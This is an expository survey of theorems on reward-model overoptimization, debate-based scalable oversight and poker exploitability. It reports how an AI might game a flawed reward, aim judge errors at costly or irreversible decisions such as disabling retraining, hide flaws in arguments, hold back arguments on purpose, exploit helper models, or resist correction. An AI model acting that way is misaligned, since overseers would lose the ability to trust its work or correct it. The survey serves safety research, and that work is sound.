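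Developers can estimate how far a trained policy has moved from the base policy by sampling its outputs and computing each one's probability under both. They can't do the same for C, because it describes a better policy that they don't have. If the base policy produces the outputs they want once in a billion samples, C is a billion. Even with ε = 0.0001, the optimal bound √(C·ε²) is then about 3 on a scale from 0 to 1.

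The theorems on best-of-n also apply to one prompt at a time, while developers usually measure error over many prompts together. A mean squared error of 0.0001 could mean ε = 0.01 on every prompt, or ε = 0.1 on one prompt in 100 and no error on the rest. In the second case, the error term at 440 draws in the table for best-of-n with C = 10 would be 2.1 for that one prompt instead of 0.21. A number of draws that is safe for most prompts can therefore be far too high for a few, and developers can't identify those few from the average error.

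## Proofs about rare, very large reward errors

Many of the guarantees so far assume that rewards lie in a fixed range, such as 0 to 1. Mroueh (2024) points out in *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* that most reward models have no such range, because their last layer can output any number. An error that almost never occurs can then be large enough to raise the average score noticeably.

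An output's score is P = V + X, where V is the true value and X is the error. The error is heavy-tailed if, for every a > 0, Pr(X > t) · e^(at) grows without limit as t grows. Otherwise it is light-tailed. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed, while a power law such as Pr(X > t) = 1/t³ is heavy-tailed. The probability of an error above 30 is 1 in 27,000 under this power law and about 1 in 10 trillion under the exponential distribution Pr(X > t) = e^(−t).

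### High scores close to the base policy

*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that if the base policy's scores are heavy-tailed, some policy has an arbitrarily high average score and an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the base policy. Suppose the base policy's score exceeds t with probability 1/t³ for every t above 1. For a large t, a new policy can multiply the probability of every output scoring above t by the same factor, so that their total probability is 10/t. These outputs have an average score of 1.5t, so they contribute 10/t × 1.5t = 15 to the new policy's average score, whatever t is. The KL divergence is about (10/t) · ln(10t²), which shrinks toward zero as t rises.

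Mroueh proves that no policy can shift the average of a quantity with standard deviation σ and bell-curve tails by more than σ√(2·KL). If the true values follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, their average can therefore change by at most √(2·KL).

| Threshold t | Share above t, base policy | Share above t, new policy | KL divergence | Gain in average score | Largest change in average true value |
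|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 15 | 0.55 |
| 100,000 | 1 in 10¹⁵ | 1 in 10,000 | 0.0024 | 15 | 0.07 |
| 10 million | 1 in 10²¹ | 1 in a million | 0.00003 | 15 | 0.008 |

All three policies have a smaller KL divergence from the base policy than best-of-two sampling, whose divergence is 0.19. Replacing the 10 with a large enough number makes the gain in score as large as desired.

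The general proof follows the same steps. For a threshold t, the policy needs a KL divergence of at most about (c/t) · log(1/Pr(P > t)) to gain c. For heavy-tailed scores, the logarithm grows more slowly than t, so this bound approaches zero as t increases. For exponential scores, the logarithm equals t, so a gain of 10 requires a KL divergence of about 10 at any high threshold.

Kwa and colleagues call the result "catastrophic Goodhart", meaning a very high score with no more true value than the base policy. The term doesn't imply that true value collapses, and in the table the amounts in the last column also limit how far it can fall.

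The theorem shows that such policies exist, but not that training finds them. With heavy-tailed scores, the average score minus a KL penalty has no maximum, so the outcome depends on how training proceeds. Kwa and colleagues think a cap on the KL divergence would probably leave the true value near its starting level. With a cap of 0.15, a policy that aims for scores above 10 million in 0.36 percent of its outputs gains about 54,000 on the proxy. If the policy used the same KL divergence to improve its ordinary answers, it would gain at most 0.55.

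The result extends to language models that write one token at a time, as long as the score depends only on the finished text. A model with a length limit can write only finitely many texts, so its scores have a maximum and can't strictly be heavy-tailed. The theorem is still a good guide if the scores follow a heavy tail up to very large values.

Other distances are large for these policies. The chi-squared divergence, for example, rises from 100,000 in the first row of the table to a billion in the last. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, prove that a limit on Rényi divergence, a family that includes a logarithmic form of chi-squared, also limits the gain in score whenever the tail falls like exp(−t^θ) for some θ > 0. Best-of-n sampling is also fairly safe from very large scores. With the heavy tail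 Pr(P > t) = exp(−√t), the best of 1,000 draws scores 58 on average and the best of a million scores 209. But these results limit only the score, and the true value can still stagnate or fall.

### Independent errors with light tails

Kwa and colleagues also prove a positive result. Suppose V and X are independent and light-tailed, and V has no upper limit. Then, as the weight τ of the KL penalty shrinks, the true value of the policy that maximizes average score minus the penalty rises without limit.

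Training multiplies each output's probability by exp(P/τ), which equals exp(V/τ) · exp(X/τ). Because X is independent of V, the second factor has the same average at every level of V and cancels out when the probabilities are rescaled. V therefore has the same distribution as if the developer had trained on the true reward with the same τ. If V is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, setting τ = 0.5 raises its average by 2 with or without the error, and the error's only effect is to move the policy farther from the base policy.

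The argument works at every τ for bell-curve errors, but it only partly covers exponential errors, even though they count as light-tailed. If Pr(X > t) = e^(−t), the average of exp(X/τ) is infinite when τ ≤ 1, and no best policy exists. When τ > 1, the gain in V in this example is less than 1. The theorem therefore needs errors whose tails are lighter than any exponential.

### Selecting the highest scores

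Kwa and colleagues prove similar results for an optimizer that picks at random among the options scoring above a threshold. If the error is independent of the true value and has a sufficiently heavier tail, the average true value of the selected options returns to the base policy's average as the threshold rises. If the error's tail is lighter than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the average instead rises without limit.

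*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes two ways selection can fail. Further optimization is useless under the weak form of Goodhart's law and harmful under the strong form, because score and true value are then negatively correlated among the top options. The table below gives the average true value of the selected options in one of the paper's setups, where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1 and the error is independent.

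| Error | All options | Top 5% | Top 0.18% | Top 1 in 89,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bell curve, standard deviation 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.96 | 0.98 |
| Exponential, average 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Power law, Pr(X > t) = (0.1/t)³ | 0.50 | 0.92 | 0.75 | 0.56 |

With exponential errors, selecting more strictly than the top 10 percent changes nothing, which is the weak form. The power law leads to the strong form. An option worth 0 needs an error above 2 to score above 2, and such errors average 3, so its average score when selected is 3. An option worth 1 needs an error above only 1, and such errors average 1.5, so its average score when selected is 2.5. Among the selected options, the worse ones therefore tend to have higher scores.

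The power-law case would count as weak under Majka and El-Mhamdi's later definitions, because the true value falls back to its starting average rather than to its minimum.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive a rule of thumb for how selective an optimizer can safely be when errors are heavy-tailed. If the correlation between proxy and goal is 0.99, the optimizer should keep at least the top 14 percent of options. Keeping only the top 1 percent requires a correlation of 0.99995. The rule can be stricter than necessary. In the power-law row, the correlation is 0.96, so the rule sets the limit at the top 30 percent, but the true value keeps improving until selection narrows to about the top 8 percent.

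A heavy-tailed error also does no lasting harm if the true value has an even heavier tail. For power laws that meet this condition, El-Mhamdi and Hoang prove that the correlation between the proxy and the true value among the top options approaches 1.

### Errors that depend on the true value

Independence is a strong assumption, since a reward model may make its largest errors on particularly bad outputs. Majka and El-Mhamdi drop it. In their bell-curve case, V has variance a, X has variance b, and the covariance between them is c. Among options that score above a high threshold m, the average true value is about

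m · (a + c) / (a + b + 2c).

With a = 1, b = 0.25 and c = 0, raising the threshold m by 1 raises the average true value of the selected options by about 0.8. Among these options, the correlation between score and true value is about 2.24/m. It vanishes as m grows because almost every option above a very high threshold is only just above it. At m = 100, the selected scores exceed the threshold by about 0.01 on average, while true values at any given score have a standard deviation of 0.45. The scores therefore barely help to rank the selected options, even though the group as a whole has very high true value.

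Covariance changes the coefficient, which falls to 0.71 if c = 0.25 and rises to 1 if c = −0.25. Majka and El-Mhamdi require the goal to vary more than the error, which keeps the coefficient positive. If instead a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each additional unit of score lowers the true value by 0.25 units, even though both tails are light. A developer could discover this problem before optimizing, because the proxy would already be negatively correlated with the true value.

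Other kinds of dependence are harder to detect. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which V follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The error is zero unless V lies between −1 and 1, where it follows a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2. The error averages zero at every level of V and has a light tail, but almost all extreme scores come from options worth between −1 and 1. However strict the selection, the average true value therefore never rises far. (Kwa and colleagues give its limit as 0. It is actually 1, because options worth nearly 1 need slightly smaller errors to pass the threshold.)

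El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct a more extreme case. The error again averages zero at every level of V and its variance is constant, but its tail is heavier where V is lower. As selection becomes stricter, the average true value falls without limit. A developer could not detect this problem by checking the error's average and variance at every level of V.

An identity in *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) helps explain these examples. The gain in true value from KL-penalized training equals the covariance, over the base policy's outputs, between an output's true value and the factor by which training multiplies its probability. Under strong optimization, this factor is enormous for a few top-scoring outputs and close to zero for the rest. The ordinary correlation weights all outputs by how common they are, so it reveals little about those few.

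An error with a lighter tail can do more harm than one with a heavier tail, as a counterexample by Majka and El-Mhamdi shows. In it, the true value is exponentially distributed with an average of 1, and large errors occur mostly on options with low true value. Above a high threshold m, the average true value is about (η/m)^(b−1), where η is the smallest possible error and b now measures how fast the error's tail falls. With η = 1 and m = 100, the average true value is 1 in 10,000 if the error exceeds t with probability 1/t², and 1 in a million if that probability is 1/t³, which is the lighter tail.

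This comparison holds the threshold fixed, and a threshold of 100 keeps one option in a million under the lighter tail but one in 10,000 under the heavier tail. If the optimizer keeps the same share of options in both cases, the harm is almost identical, because the two errors are rescaled versions of each other and rank the options in nearly the same order. The largest errors ruin the outcome because they fall on the worst options, and the weight of the tail does not measure where the errors fall.

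### What bounded rewards prevent

If no score can exceed a fixed maximum, the average score can't grow without limit. If true values are also bounded, the loss is bounded too, but it can still be large. In the earlier example with four answers, every score lay between 0 and 1, and optimizing with a KL penalty of weight 0.05 still produced the worthless answer 96 percent of the time.

Clipping rewards to a range can introduce errors. Kwa and colleagues give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no incentive to take huge gains or losses into account if its rewards were clipped. Suppose a strategy earns 1 per day for 999 days and loses 5,000 on the next. It loses about 4 per day on average, but with daily rewards clipped to between −10 and 10, it appears to earn about 0.99 per day.

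Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, study catastrophes when all true rewards lie between −1 and 1. Their agent knows its environment perfectly and maximizes a proxy. A catastrophe means doing much worse than a policy that knows nothing about the environment or the goal. In their simplest case, each outcome is safe with probability p and reachable with probability q, independently of all the others. For the agent to reach a safe outcome with probability v, the proxy must contain at least

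(1/q) · [v · log₂(v/p) + (1 − v) · log₂((1 − v)/(1 − p))]

bits of information about the true reward. The factor 1/q arises because the designer doesn't know in advance which outcomes will be reachable.

With p = 0.001, v = 0.5 and q = 1 in a million, the proxy needs about 4 million bits, or half a megabyte, which is easy to supply. But the requirement grows as safe outcomes become rarer or harder to reach. An outcome in the model can be the whole future history of a codebase, and Marklund and colleagues suggest that specifying just one might take terabytes. They also suggest that the designer might have to list millions or billions of safe outcomes, because any given one is unlikely to be reachable. The theorem assumes that the reward of one outcome gives no information about the reward of another. Marklund and colleagues extend it to groups of outcomes that share a reward, but the groups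 are still independent of each other. Reward models, by contrast, are useful because they generalize from their training examples.

The same paper gives a formal reason to optimize moderately. Under a mild condition, for any positive amount of information, there is a proxy that contains no more than that amount and that, when optimized to a suitable level, yields a better policy than the best uninformed one.

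### The argument for a limit on optimization

Maier, Maier and David (2025), in *Take Goodhart Seriously*, argue that developers of general-purpose AI need a principled limit on optimization. They start from a standard decomposition of the gap between a trained model and the best possible one:

gap = optimization error + estimation error + approximation error.

Optimization error arises when training stops short of the best fit to the data, estimation error when the data are a finite sample, and approximation error when the model can't represent the ideal solution. The total gap between the trained model and the ideal solution can't be negative, and in practice it is almost never zero. Maier and colleagues state that none of the three terms can be negative, but optimization error can be, since stopping early sometimes gives a model that does better on new data than the exact best fit. The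 training objective also differs from what the developer wants.

This part of the argument shows that deviations exist, but not that they do harm. For example, a proxy that is off by 0.001 on every option deviates from the goal, but optimizing it leads to an option at most 0.002 worse than the best one.

Maier and colleagues also claim that the strong form of Goodhart's law is a "plausible default" for general-purpose AI. They reason that developers can avoid it only if the error has a thinner tail than the goal, which is unlikely when a proxy leaves so many aspects of behavior unconstrained. They acknowledge that the underlying theorems cover specific families of distributions. Even within those families, a thinner error tail is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding the strong form. It isn't necessary because true values between 0 and 1 have no tail, yet selection with bell-curve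 errors brings them close to 1. It isn't sufficient because in Kwa and colleagues' example, errors stay between −1 and 1, yet optimization doesn't improve the true value. Showing that the strong form is the default would require evidence about which outputs reward models overrate. Tail measurements alone can't provide that evidence, though the two open reward models that Kwa and colleagues tested appeared mostly light-tailed.

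The other claim is that nobody can predict when optimization will become harmful. This is often true for a developer who has only ordinary samples from the base policy, because those samples rarely contain the errors that strong optimization finds.

*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Verdun and colleagues, 2025) gives an algorithm that uses proxy and true scores for some outputs to find the best n for best-of-n sampling. The algorithm relies on the paper's theorem that a bounded true reward has at most one turning point as n grows. The theorem can't hold as generally as stated. Suppose an answer is good only if its proxy score is in the top 10 percent but outside the top 0.1 percent, or in the top one in a million. Best-of-n then returns a good answer 10 percent of the time with one draw, 95 percent with 50 draws, 1 percent with 10,000 and almost always with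 10 million. El-Mhamdi and Hoang found a similar rise, fall and second rise in numerical calculations with one kind of heavy-tailed error.

A developer can still look for harm step by step. To test best-of-1,000, the developer can generate 100,000 answers to a set of prompts, use the reward model to pick the best of each 1,000, and send only the 100 winners to an expert. This works only if the expert can judge the winners correctly and the developer can still undo a step that went wrong. Maier and colleagues expect capable agents to resist correction, which would make some steps irreversible. That expectation rests on a separate argument about agents' instrumental goals, not on the theorems about tails.

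Maier and colleagues suggest stopping training early, with a safety margin, or restricting the model's capacity. But if developers can't locate the harmful point, they can't tell whether the margin is large enough. The theorems about average error offer a firmer basis for a limit because they don't require knowing that point. For example, a 0.1-quantilizer's expected cost is at most ten times the base policy's, whatever the shape of the error's tail.

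## Proofs about oversight with a judge who errs

A judge who errs on 1 percent of 10,000 decisions makes 100 errors, and the harm depends on where they fall. Suppose 100 of the decisions cost $100,000 each when judged wrongly, and the other 9,900 cost $10 each. Errors that fall at random cost about $101,000 in total on average. If the policy under review can choose where the errors fall, it can put all 100 on the expensive decisions, and the loss is $10 million.

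When losses add up across decisions, chosen errors cause at most 1/ε times as much loss as random ones, where ε is the error rate, and here that factor is 100. The factor can be far larger when a harmful action needs several wrong verdicts to go ahead. Suppose the 10,000 decisions are three separate approvals for each of about 3,300 harmful actions, and an action goes ahead only if the judge wrongly gives all three. Random errors would let through a total of 0.003 actions on average, and chosen errors would let through 33.

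Results in learning theory usually guarantee a success rate of 1 − ε and treat the failures as randomly distributed. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) points out that the worst case for safety is a system that controls where its failures occur. The system may not need to do this deliberately. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) argues that optimization concentrates an AI agent's mistakes among those that human reviewers are least likely to catch. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues warn that evaluators' biases can make human oversight errors systematic too.

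### When single errors are cheap

Paul Christiano, in *low stakes alignment*, calls a situation low-stakes if only the system's average behavior over long periods matters. "Long" means much longer than developers need to collect new data and retrain the system. Let D be the most that one decision can change the expected outcome, assuming good behavior afterward, and let k be the number of decisions before retraining takes effect. Over T decisions, the goal is to lose no more than about

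D · k · √T

compared with an aligned system. This is a regret bound like those for online learners, so it can hold even if an adversary picks the inputs. With D = $10, k = 1 and T = 10,000, the loss is about $1,000, or 10 cents per decision. If retraining takes effect only after 100 decisions, the bound rises to $100,000, which is everything at stake. If a single decision can cost $10 million, the bound is $1 billion even with k = 1.

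Christiano assumes a perfect objective. A judge with a blind spot gives the same wrong verdict after every retraining, so the bound covers how well the policy learns from the judge but not the judge's own errors. The √T rate is also proven only for convex losses, though Christiano gives heuristic reasons to expect something similar for neural networks.

Low stakes don't guarantee safety either. Christiano describes a world that deteriorates through thousands of small changes that people can't understand. This could happen even if the judge is right about every change. UK AISI's *Evaluation and Guarantees in Reinforcement Learning* notes that a task can have many correct solutions, and a misaligned system could keep choosing the ones that also serve another aim.

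In a high-stakes setting, a single error may be irreversible, for instance because it disables the retraining process. Suppose one decision in 10,000 is irreversible in this way and the judge errs on 1 percent of decisions. If the errors fall at random, the judge gets the irreversible decision right 99 percent of the time, but if the policy can choose where they fall, the judge gets it wrong. Christiano treats such catastrophes as the other half of the alignment problem and says it is not yet clear how to formulate that half.

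### Debate as an interactive proof

Even in low-stakes settings, someone has to correctly judge work that is too complex to check directly. Complexity theorists study a similar problem in interactive proofs, where a powerful but untrusted prover tries to convince a much weaker verifier. A verifier who could never construct a school timetable can still check a finished one for clashes. Convincing the verifier that no valid timetable exists is harder, and it helps to have an opponent who disputes the prover's claims.

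In 2018 Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed having two AI systems argue for opposing answers in front of a human judge. One debater, Alice, claims a result for a long computation and says what state the computation was in halfway through. The other, Bob, picks the half he thinks contains an error, and they repeat this on that half. After 20 rounds they have narrowed a million steps down to one, which the judge checks.

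Classical results show that a single prover is enough when the verifier has the computation's full definition. Human judgment is more like a black box that answers questions but has no code to inspect. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023), in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate*, point out that the main theorems about single provers are false for computations that consult a black box. Using two competing provers avoids this problem.

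The 2018 analysis assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater has only a little more work than the task itself requires:

1. Alice carries out the task and writes down all T steps, predicting the human verdict wherever a step depends on one.
2. Bob names a step that he says is wrong.
3. The judge checks that step alone.

The judge avoids reading the whole transcript by questioning separate copies of the debaters, which cannot coordinate their answers. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that the honest debater always wins with about T · log T work, even against an opponent with unlimited computing power. The number of human judgments does not depend on T.

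In this theorem, an answer is "correct" if people would reach it by reviewing every step, so a step that people always misjudge stays misjudged. A second theorem allows verdicts to vary at random. Suppose Alice leaves a study out of a literature review and predicts that three in four raters would call it flawed. If Bob objects, raters vote on the study, and Alice wins if the share who call it flawed is close enough to three quarters.

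This version requires a limit on how far small errors can spread. If the probability of every verdict shifts by at most δ, the probability of the final answer must shift by less than K·δ. The honest side then wins at least 60 percent of the time, and repetition can raise that rate. The number of human judgments grows with K², and K can be as large as T, in which case the protocol doesn't reduce the number of judgments needed. Even for K = 1, the published protocol requires 192 · 150² · log 100 judgments of the disputed step, or about 20 million.

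### Flaws that neither debater can find

In doubly-efficient debate, Alice has to write out every step, which may be impractical for a large piece of software. Recursive debate is shorter because she only breaks a claim into subclaims, and Bob picks one to pursue. But Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that a dishonest Alice can exploit this by hiding a flaw where neither debater can find it, which is known as the obfuscated-arguments problem.

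Suppose Alice claims that a 600-digit number is prime, but it is the product of two large primes. Bob can run a fast test that shows the number is composite but doesn't reveal its factors. Alice splits the numbers between 1 and this number into ten ranges and claims that none of them contains a factor. Bob knows that at least one of these claims is false, but not which one. He picks a range, Alice splits it into ten more, and they repeat this until one number is left. If Bob guesses each time, he ends up at a factor about twice in 10⁶⁰⁰ debates.

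Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, change Bob's job. He no longer has to find the flaw and only estimates how likely each subclaim is to be true:

1. Alice answers the main question, and Bob estimates the probability that the answer is yes. Alice earns a small reward if a random draw from Bob's estimate matches her answer.
2. Alice breaks the question into q subclaims and says whether Bob's estimate was too high, too low or about right.
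3. Bob estimates the probabilities of the subclaims. Alice gains if they imply an error in the direction she named, and loses if they imply the opposite.
4. Alice picks a subclaim, and they repeat steps 2 and 3 for larger rewards.
5. After d levels, a human verdict takes the place of Bob's estimates.

Bob loses whatever Alice gains. In the prime number example, Bob can give each of the ten claims a 10 percent chance of being false. Alice can't find the false one either, so she will probably pick a true one, where Bob is off by only 10 percentage points. At the next level he is off by about 1 point, so Alice gains almost nothing from the hidden flaw.

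### The stability assumption

Bob's caution could also defeat an honest Alice, since slight doubts about many subclaims can add up to serious doubt about the conclusion. The theorem therefore requires her argument to be stable. A step is ρ-stable if, whenever each subclaim's answer is wrong with probability at most ε, the conclusion is wrong with probability at most ρ·ε, even if the errors are correlated.

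Suppose a claim is true if most of 99 published papers support it. If 66 papers support it, at least 17 of them have to be wrong to overturn the majority. Errors spread evenly over the 66 can do this only if each paper is wrong about 26 percent of the time, so ρ is 66/17, or about 3.9. If only 50 papers support the claim, one wrong paper is enough and ρ is 50. A claim that needs all 99 papers to be right has ρ = 99. (An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which made its main theorem wrong. Three of the current authors found and fixed the error.)

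The corrected theorem has two parts:

- If Alice knows the correct answers to all the subclaims and her steps are ρ-stable, her expected payoff is at least 1/ρ^(d+1), whatever Bob does.
- For every Alice, honest or not, there is a Bob who keeps her average payoff to at most (the share of questions she answers correctly)/ρ^(d+1) + η.

Here η is a margin that Bob can shrink with more computation. The second part does not require stability, so an unstable argument can make an honest Alice lose but does not help a dishonest one. The theorem implies that if Alice commits to a strategy and Bob best responds, as in the definition of the Stackelberg value, her best strategy is to answer almost every question correctly. With ρ = 2 and d = 5, she answers more than 95 percent correctly, provided that at most 0.016 percent of questions lack a suitable argument.

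Bob's computation grows in proportion to q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η², where n is the length of the question. With ten subclaims per step (q = 10), five levels (d = 5), a 1,000-bit question and η = 0.001, he needs about 3 × 10²⁰ operations, ignoring constant factors, and many of these are calls to Alice. Checking every claim at the bottom of the debate would take only 100,000 verdicts, so the bound improves on exhaustive checking only in much deeper debates. The proof shows that such a Bob exists, but the procedure that constructs him requires the true answers, so in practice training would have to find him.

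*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) gives a stronger guarantee with a simpler rule. Alice states an answer to every subclaim. Bob calculates ρ from the structure of the argument, and Alice loses if ρ exceeds an agreed limit. Otherwise Bob picks a subclaim at random, weighted so that he has at least a 1/ρ chance of picking a false one if the conclusion is false. With 66 supporting papers, he picks one of the 66 at random. After d levels, the judge checks a single claim.

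An honest Alice with a sufficiently stable argument always wins, and a false answer loses with probability at least 1/ρᵈ on every question, not just on average. For ρ = 4 and three levels of 99 papers each, that bound is 1 in 64, so about 190 repetitions catch a false answer with 95 percent probability. The full argument, by comparison, has 970,299 claims at the bottom level. Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol can do much better if it has access only to human verdicts and no other information about how people reach them.

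By the same reasoning, wrong verdicts at the bottom level can overturn the main answer only if Bob's sampling lands on one of them with probability at least 1/ρᵈ. With ρ = 4 and three levels, this threshold is about 1.6 percent. A judge who errs on 1 percent of the questions, weighted by how often Bob picks them, therefore cannot change the answer, even if an adversary chooses which 1 percent. With four levels the threshold falls to 0.4 percent, and the same judge is no longer accurate enough.

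It is still unknown how often real arguments are this stable. UK AISI's *Computational Complexity Theory* predicts that most computations will include at least one unstable step, such as interpreting the question at the start, where a mistake invalidates everything that follows. It suggests looking for a natural-language equivalent of error correction, which keeps a computation reliable even when parts of it fail.

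Stability can make the second debater unnecessary. In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) consider computations whose output stays the same if any ε-fraction of the human answers changes. A single untrusted prover can then convince a verifier who checks about 1/ε human answers, or around 100 for ε = 0.01, ignoring constant and logarithmic factors. If the output depends on every answer, the verifier may have to check them all.

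Chen and colleagues suggest making a task more stable by asking several people and taking the majority answer. If three judges each err on 1 percent of questions, the majority errs on 0.03 percent when their errors are independent, but still on 1 percent when they all make the same errors.

### Treating human error as an unknown fraction

Brown-Cohen and colleagues ended their 2023 paper by asking what debate can guarantee if the judge is wrong on some subset of questions. UK AISI's *dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* proposes assuming that people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions from some distribution, without assuming which ones. An extra rule in the debate then lets Bob mark up to an ε-fraction of the questions and replace the judge's answers to them with anything he likes.

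When both sides have unlimited computing power, Alice can win if and only if she has an argument that survives every choice Bob could make. If some choice would flip the result, the protocol reports uncertainty. This is robust optimization applied to verdicts. Suppose a claim needs a majority of 10,000 equally weighted verdicts and ε is 0.01, so Bob can flip 100 of them. With 5,200 verdicts in favor, the claim survives the flips, but with 5,040 it would not, so the protocol reports uncertainty.

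The main difficulty is choosing the distribution of questions over which to measure the judge's error rate, ε. People may be wrong on 1 percent of the questions they normally meet, but trained debaters can steer toward strange ones. If debaters make the questions that people get wrong 100 times as common, a debate could consist entirely of those questions. Reward models that are accurate on average have the same problem. UK AISI notes that developers can instead measure ε on the questions that trained debaters ask. Developers can observe that distribution, but the error rate on it is still an assumption, and further training can change it.

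A reader commented on the proposal that the distribution can also be too broad. If it covers every conceivable question, the few that matter for one debate may make up far less than an ε-fraction of it. Bob could then rewrite all the relevant answers and defeat any argument that depends on human judgment, which leaves the protocol uncertain about nearly everything. Narrowing the distribution makes it easier for the debaters to shape.

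Another commenter asks how anyone could measure ε without true answers to compare with. One suggested method is to have larger teams of experts recheck a sample with more time. The other is to raise ε until the system stops making useful progress and then lower it slightly. The respondent concedes that the second method sets ε by what keeps the system competitive rather than by what is safe.

*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) instead bounds the errors in each round of checking, with one limit on how often a check passes a false claim and another on how often the person carries out the check incorrectly. If these limits are 20 and 5 percent, a false claim passes one round at most 25 percent of the time and five rounds at most 0.1 percent of the time, provided both limits hold in every round, whatever happened in earlier ones. Someone who has misunderstood the check will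 repeat the mistake in every round, and the second limit then fails.

### Errors during training and after it

These protocols assume debaters who already know what the judge will accept. *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (Lechner, Pathak and colleagues, 2026) studies debaters who have to learn this from verdicts and never see the true answers. Wrong verdicts do more damage here than in ordinary online learning. If a learner can master a problem with 10 mistakes when all feedback is correct, 100 wrong labels raise the total to about 140 in ordinary online learning, ignoring constants. The paper proves that in some debate problems of the same difficulty, 100 wrong verdicts force every learner to make on the order of 1,000 mistakes. A judge who errs on 1 percent of 10,000 questions could thus produce a system that errs on about 10 percent of them.

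Suppose training succeeds anyway and leaves a system that errs on 1 percent of its training questions. These random errors could still have correlations and structure that subvert human intent in deployment, and UK AISI's *How we're addressing the gap between AI capabilities and mitigations* lists ensuring that they don't as an open problem. A bound on the error rate doesn't rule this out, because the rate is the same whether 100 errors in 10,000 decisions are scattered over a year or all fall on the same day. If three copies of one model give the three approvals in the opening example, they may also fail together, which would remove the protection from requiring all three.

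*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* predicts that AI systems' errors will be more correlated than people's because the systems share weights, data and training methods. A forum version of the same work adds that debate and similar protocols have no good way to combine correlated evidence. The definition of stability allows for correlated errors within a step, but only if each answer's own error probability is small, so it gives no protection on questions that the system always gets wrong.

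Treating accidental and intentional mistakes differently may help make progress. UK AISI's researchers expect that avoiding only intentional mistakes requires less stability than avoiding all mistakes, though nobody has proved this.

### Whether the helpers can be exploited

Bob is also an AI system, so the policy might exploit Bob instead of the human judge. FAR.AI's essay *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* makes this objection to most alignment proposals, which use helper models to train or check a main model. It rates the risk as high for debate and for learned reward models, which both train the main model on the helper's feedback. A debate may catch a trick that works only on the person, but not one that also works on the helper.

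The theorems partly answer this objection. In prover-estimator debate, there is a good Bob for every Alice, including one who looks for weaknesses in her opponent. But the right Bob depends on Alice, so a Bob who stops learning while she continues has no guarantee. Li and colleagues' protocol leaves less to exploit because Bob never judges whether a claim is true. He solves a linear program and picks a subclaim at random, and ordinary software could probably do both once the structure of the argument is clear. Chen and colleagues' protocol has no helper. All three protocols still depend on the human verdicts at the end.

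Developers can also keep correcting the helper as the policy finds weaknesses in it. FAR.AI's essay argues that the policy may find them faster than people can correct them. If so, in Christiano's terms, the loss before each correction is too large for the low-stakes bound to be useful.

The essay favors methods that tolerate faulty helpers, such as iterated amplification, in which a model answers hard questions by asking copies of itself simpler ones. The model has a reason to avoid questions that would make its copies fail, though one bad answer could still cause errors in the others. In 2023 FAR.AI estimated a 20 percent chance that adversarial robustness would be solved before AI transforms society, and a 35 percent chance that it would never be solved.

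A debater might also hold back on purpose. If Bob sees a flaw but never mentions it, training never rewards him for pointing it out, and the debate settles on a wrong answer. To test for this, UK AISI suggests freezing one debater and continuing to train the other against it. If the extra training is strong enough to bring out a hidden argument and the frozen debater's reward still barely falls, that is some evidence that neither was holding back.

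## Experiments in poker and Go, where exploitability can be measured

Theorems about oversight depend on a human judge whose error rate is hard to measure. In a game, the rules determine exactly who wins and by how much, so all the error lies in the program's strategy. The optimizer is the opponent. Researchers can freeze a program and search for the opponent that beats it by the most.

The exploitability of a strategy is how much less it earns against its worst possible opponent than a perfect strategy would. In some poker games, researchers can compute this exactly. In larger games, any opponent that beats the strategy gives a lower bound on its exploitability, since the worst opponent does at least as well.

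### Poker programs that lost little to each other

The poker figures below are in mbb, thousandths of a big blind per hand. The big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that start each hand. A player who always folds loses 500 mbb in one seat and 1,000 in the other, or 750 on average.

Heads-up limit hold'em is a two-player game with fixed bet sizes and about 3 × 10¹⁴ decision points. In *Heads-Up Limit Hold'em Poker Is Solved*, Bowling, Burch and colleagues (2017) describe Cepheus, a strategy for this game with an exploitability of 0.986 mbb (thousandths of a big blind) per game. They computed it by having two regret-minimizing algorithms play each other for 68.5 days on 4,800 processor cores, which works because low regret limits exploitability in a zero-sum game. Someone who played the perfect counter-strategy against Cepheus for 12 hours a day over 70 years would have about a 1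 in 20 chance of finishing behind.

Earlier programs had lost to one another by small margins and seemed to be approaching perfect play. An exact calculation of their exploitability showed otherwise:

| Program | Loss to Cepheus (mbb) | Loss to the worst opponent (mbb) |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperborean 2008 | 22.5 | 267 |
| Hyperborean 2009 | 18.9 | 441 |
| Hyperborean 2011 | 8.0 | 106 |
| CFR-BR 2012 | 9.2 | 37 |

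Cepheus plays the same way against everyone, so an opponent that targets a particular program's mistakes can win far more against that program than Cepheus does. The 2009 version of Hyperborean did better than its predecessor against Cepheus but was much more exploitable. Its developers had solved a simplified game in separate fragments, which allowed finer detail but came without a guarantee.

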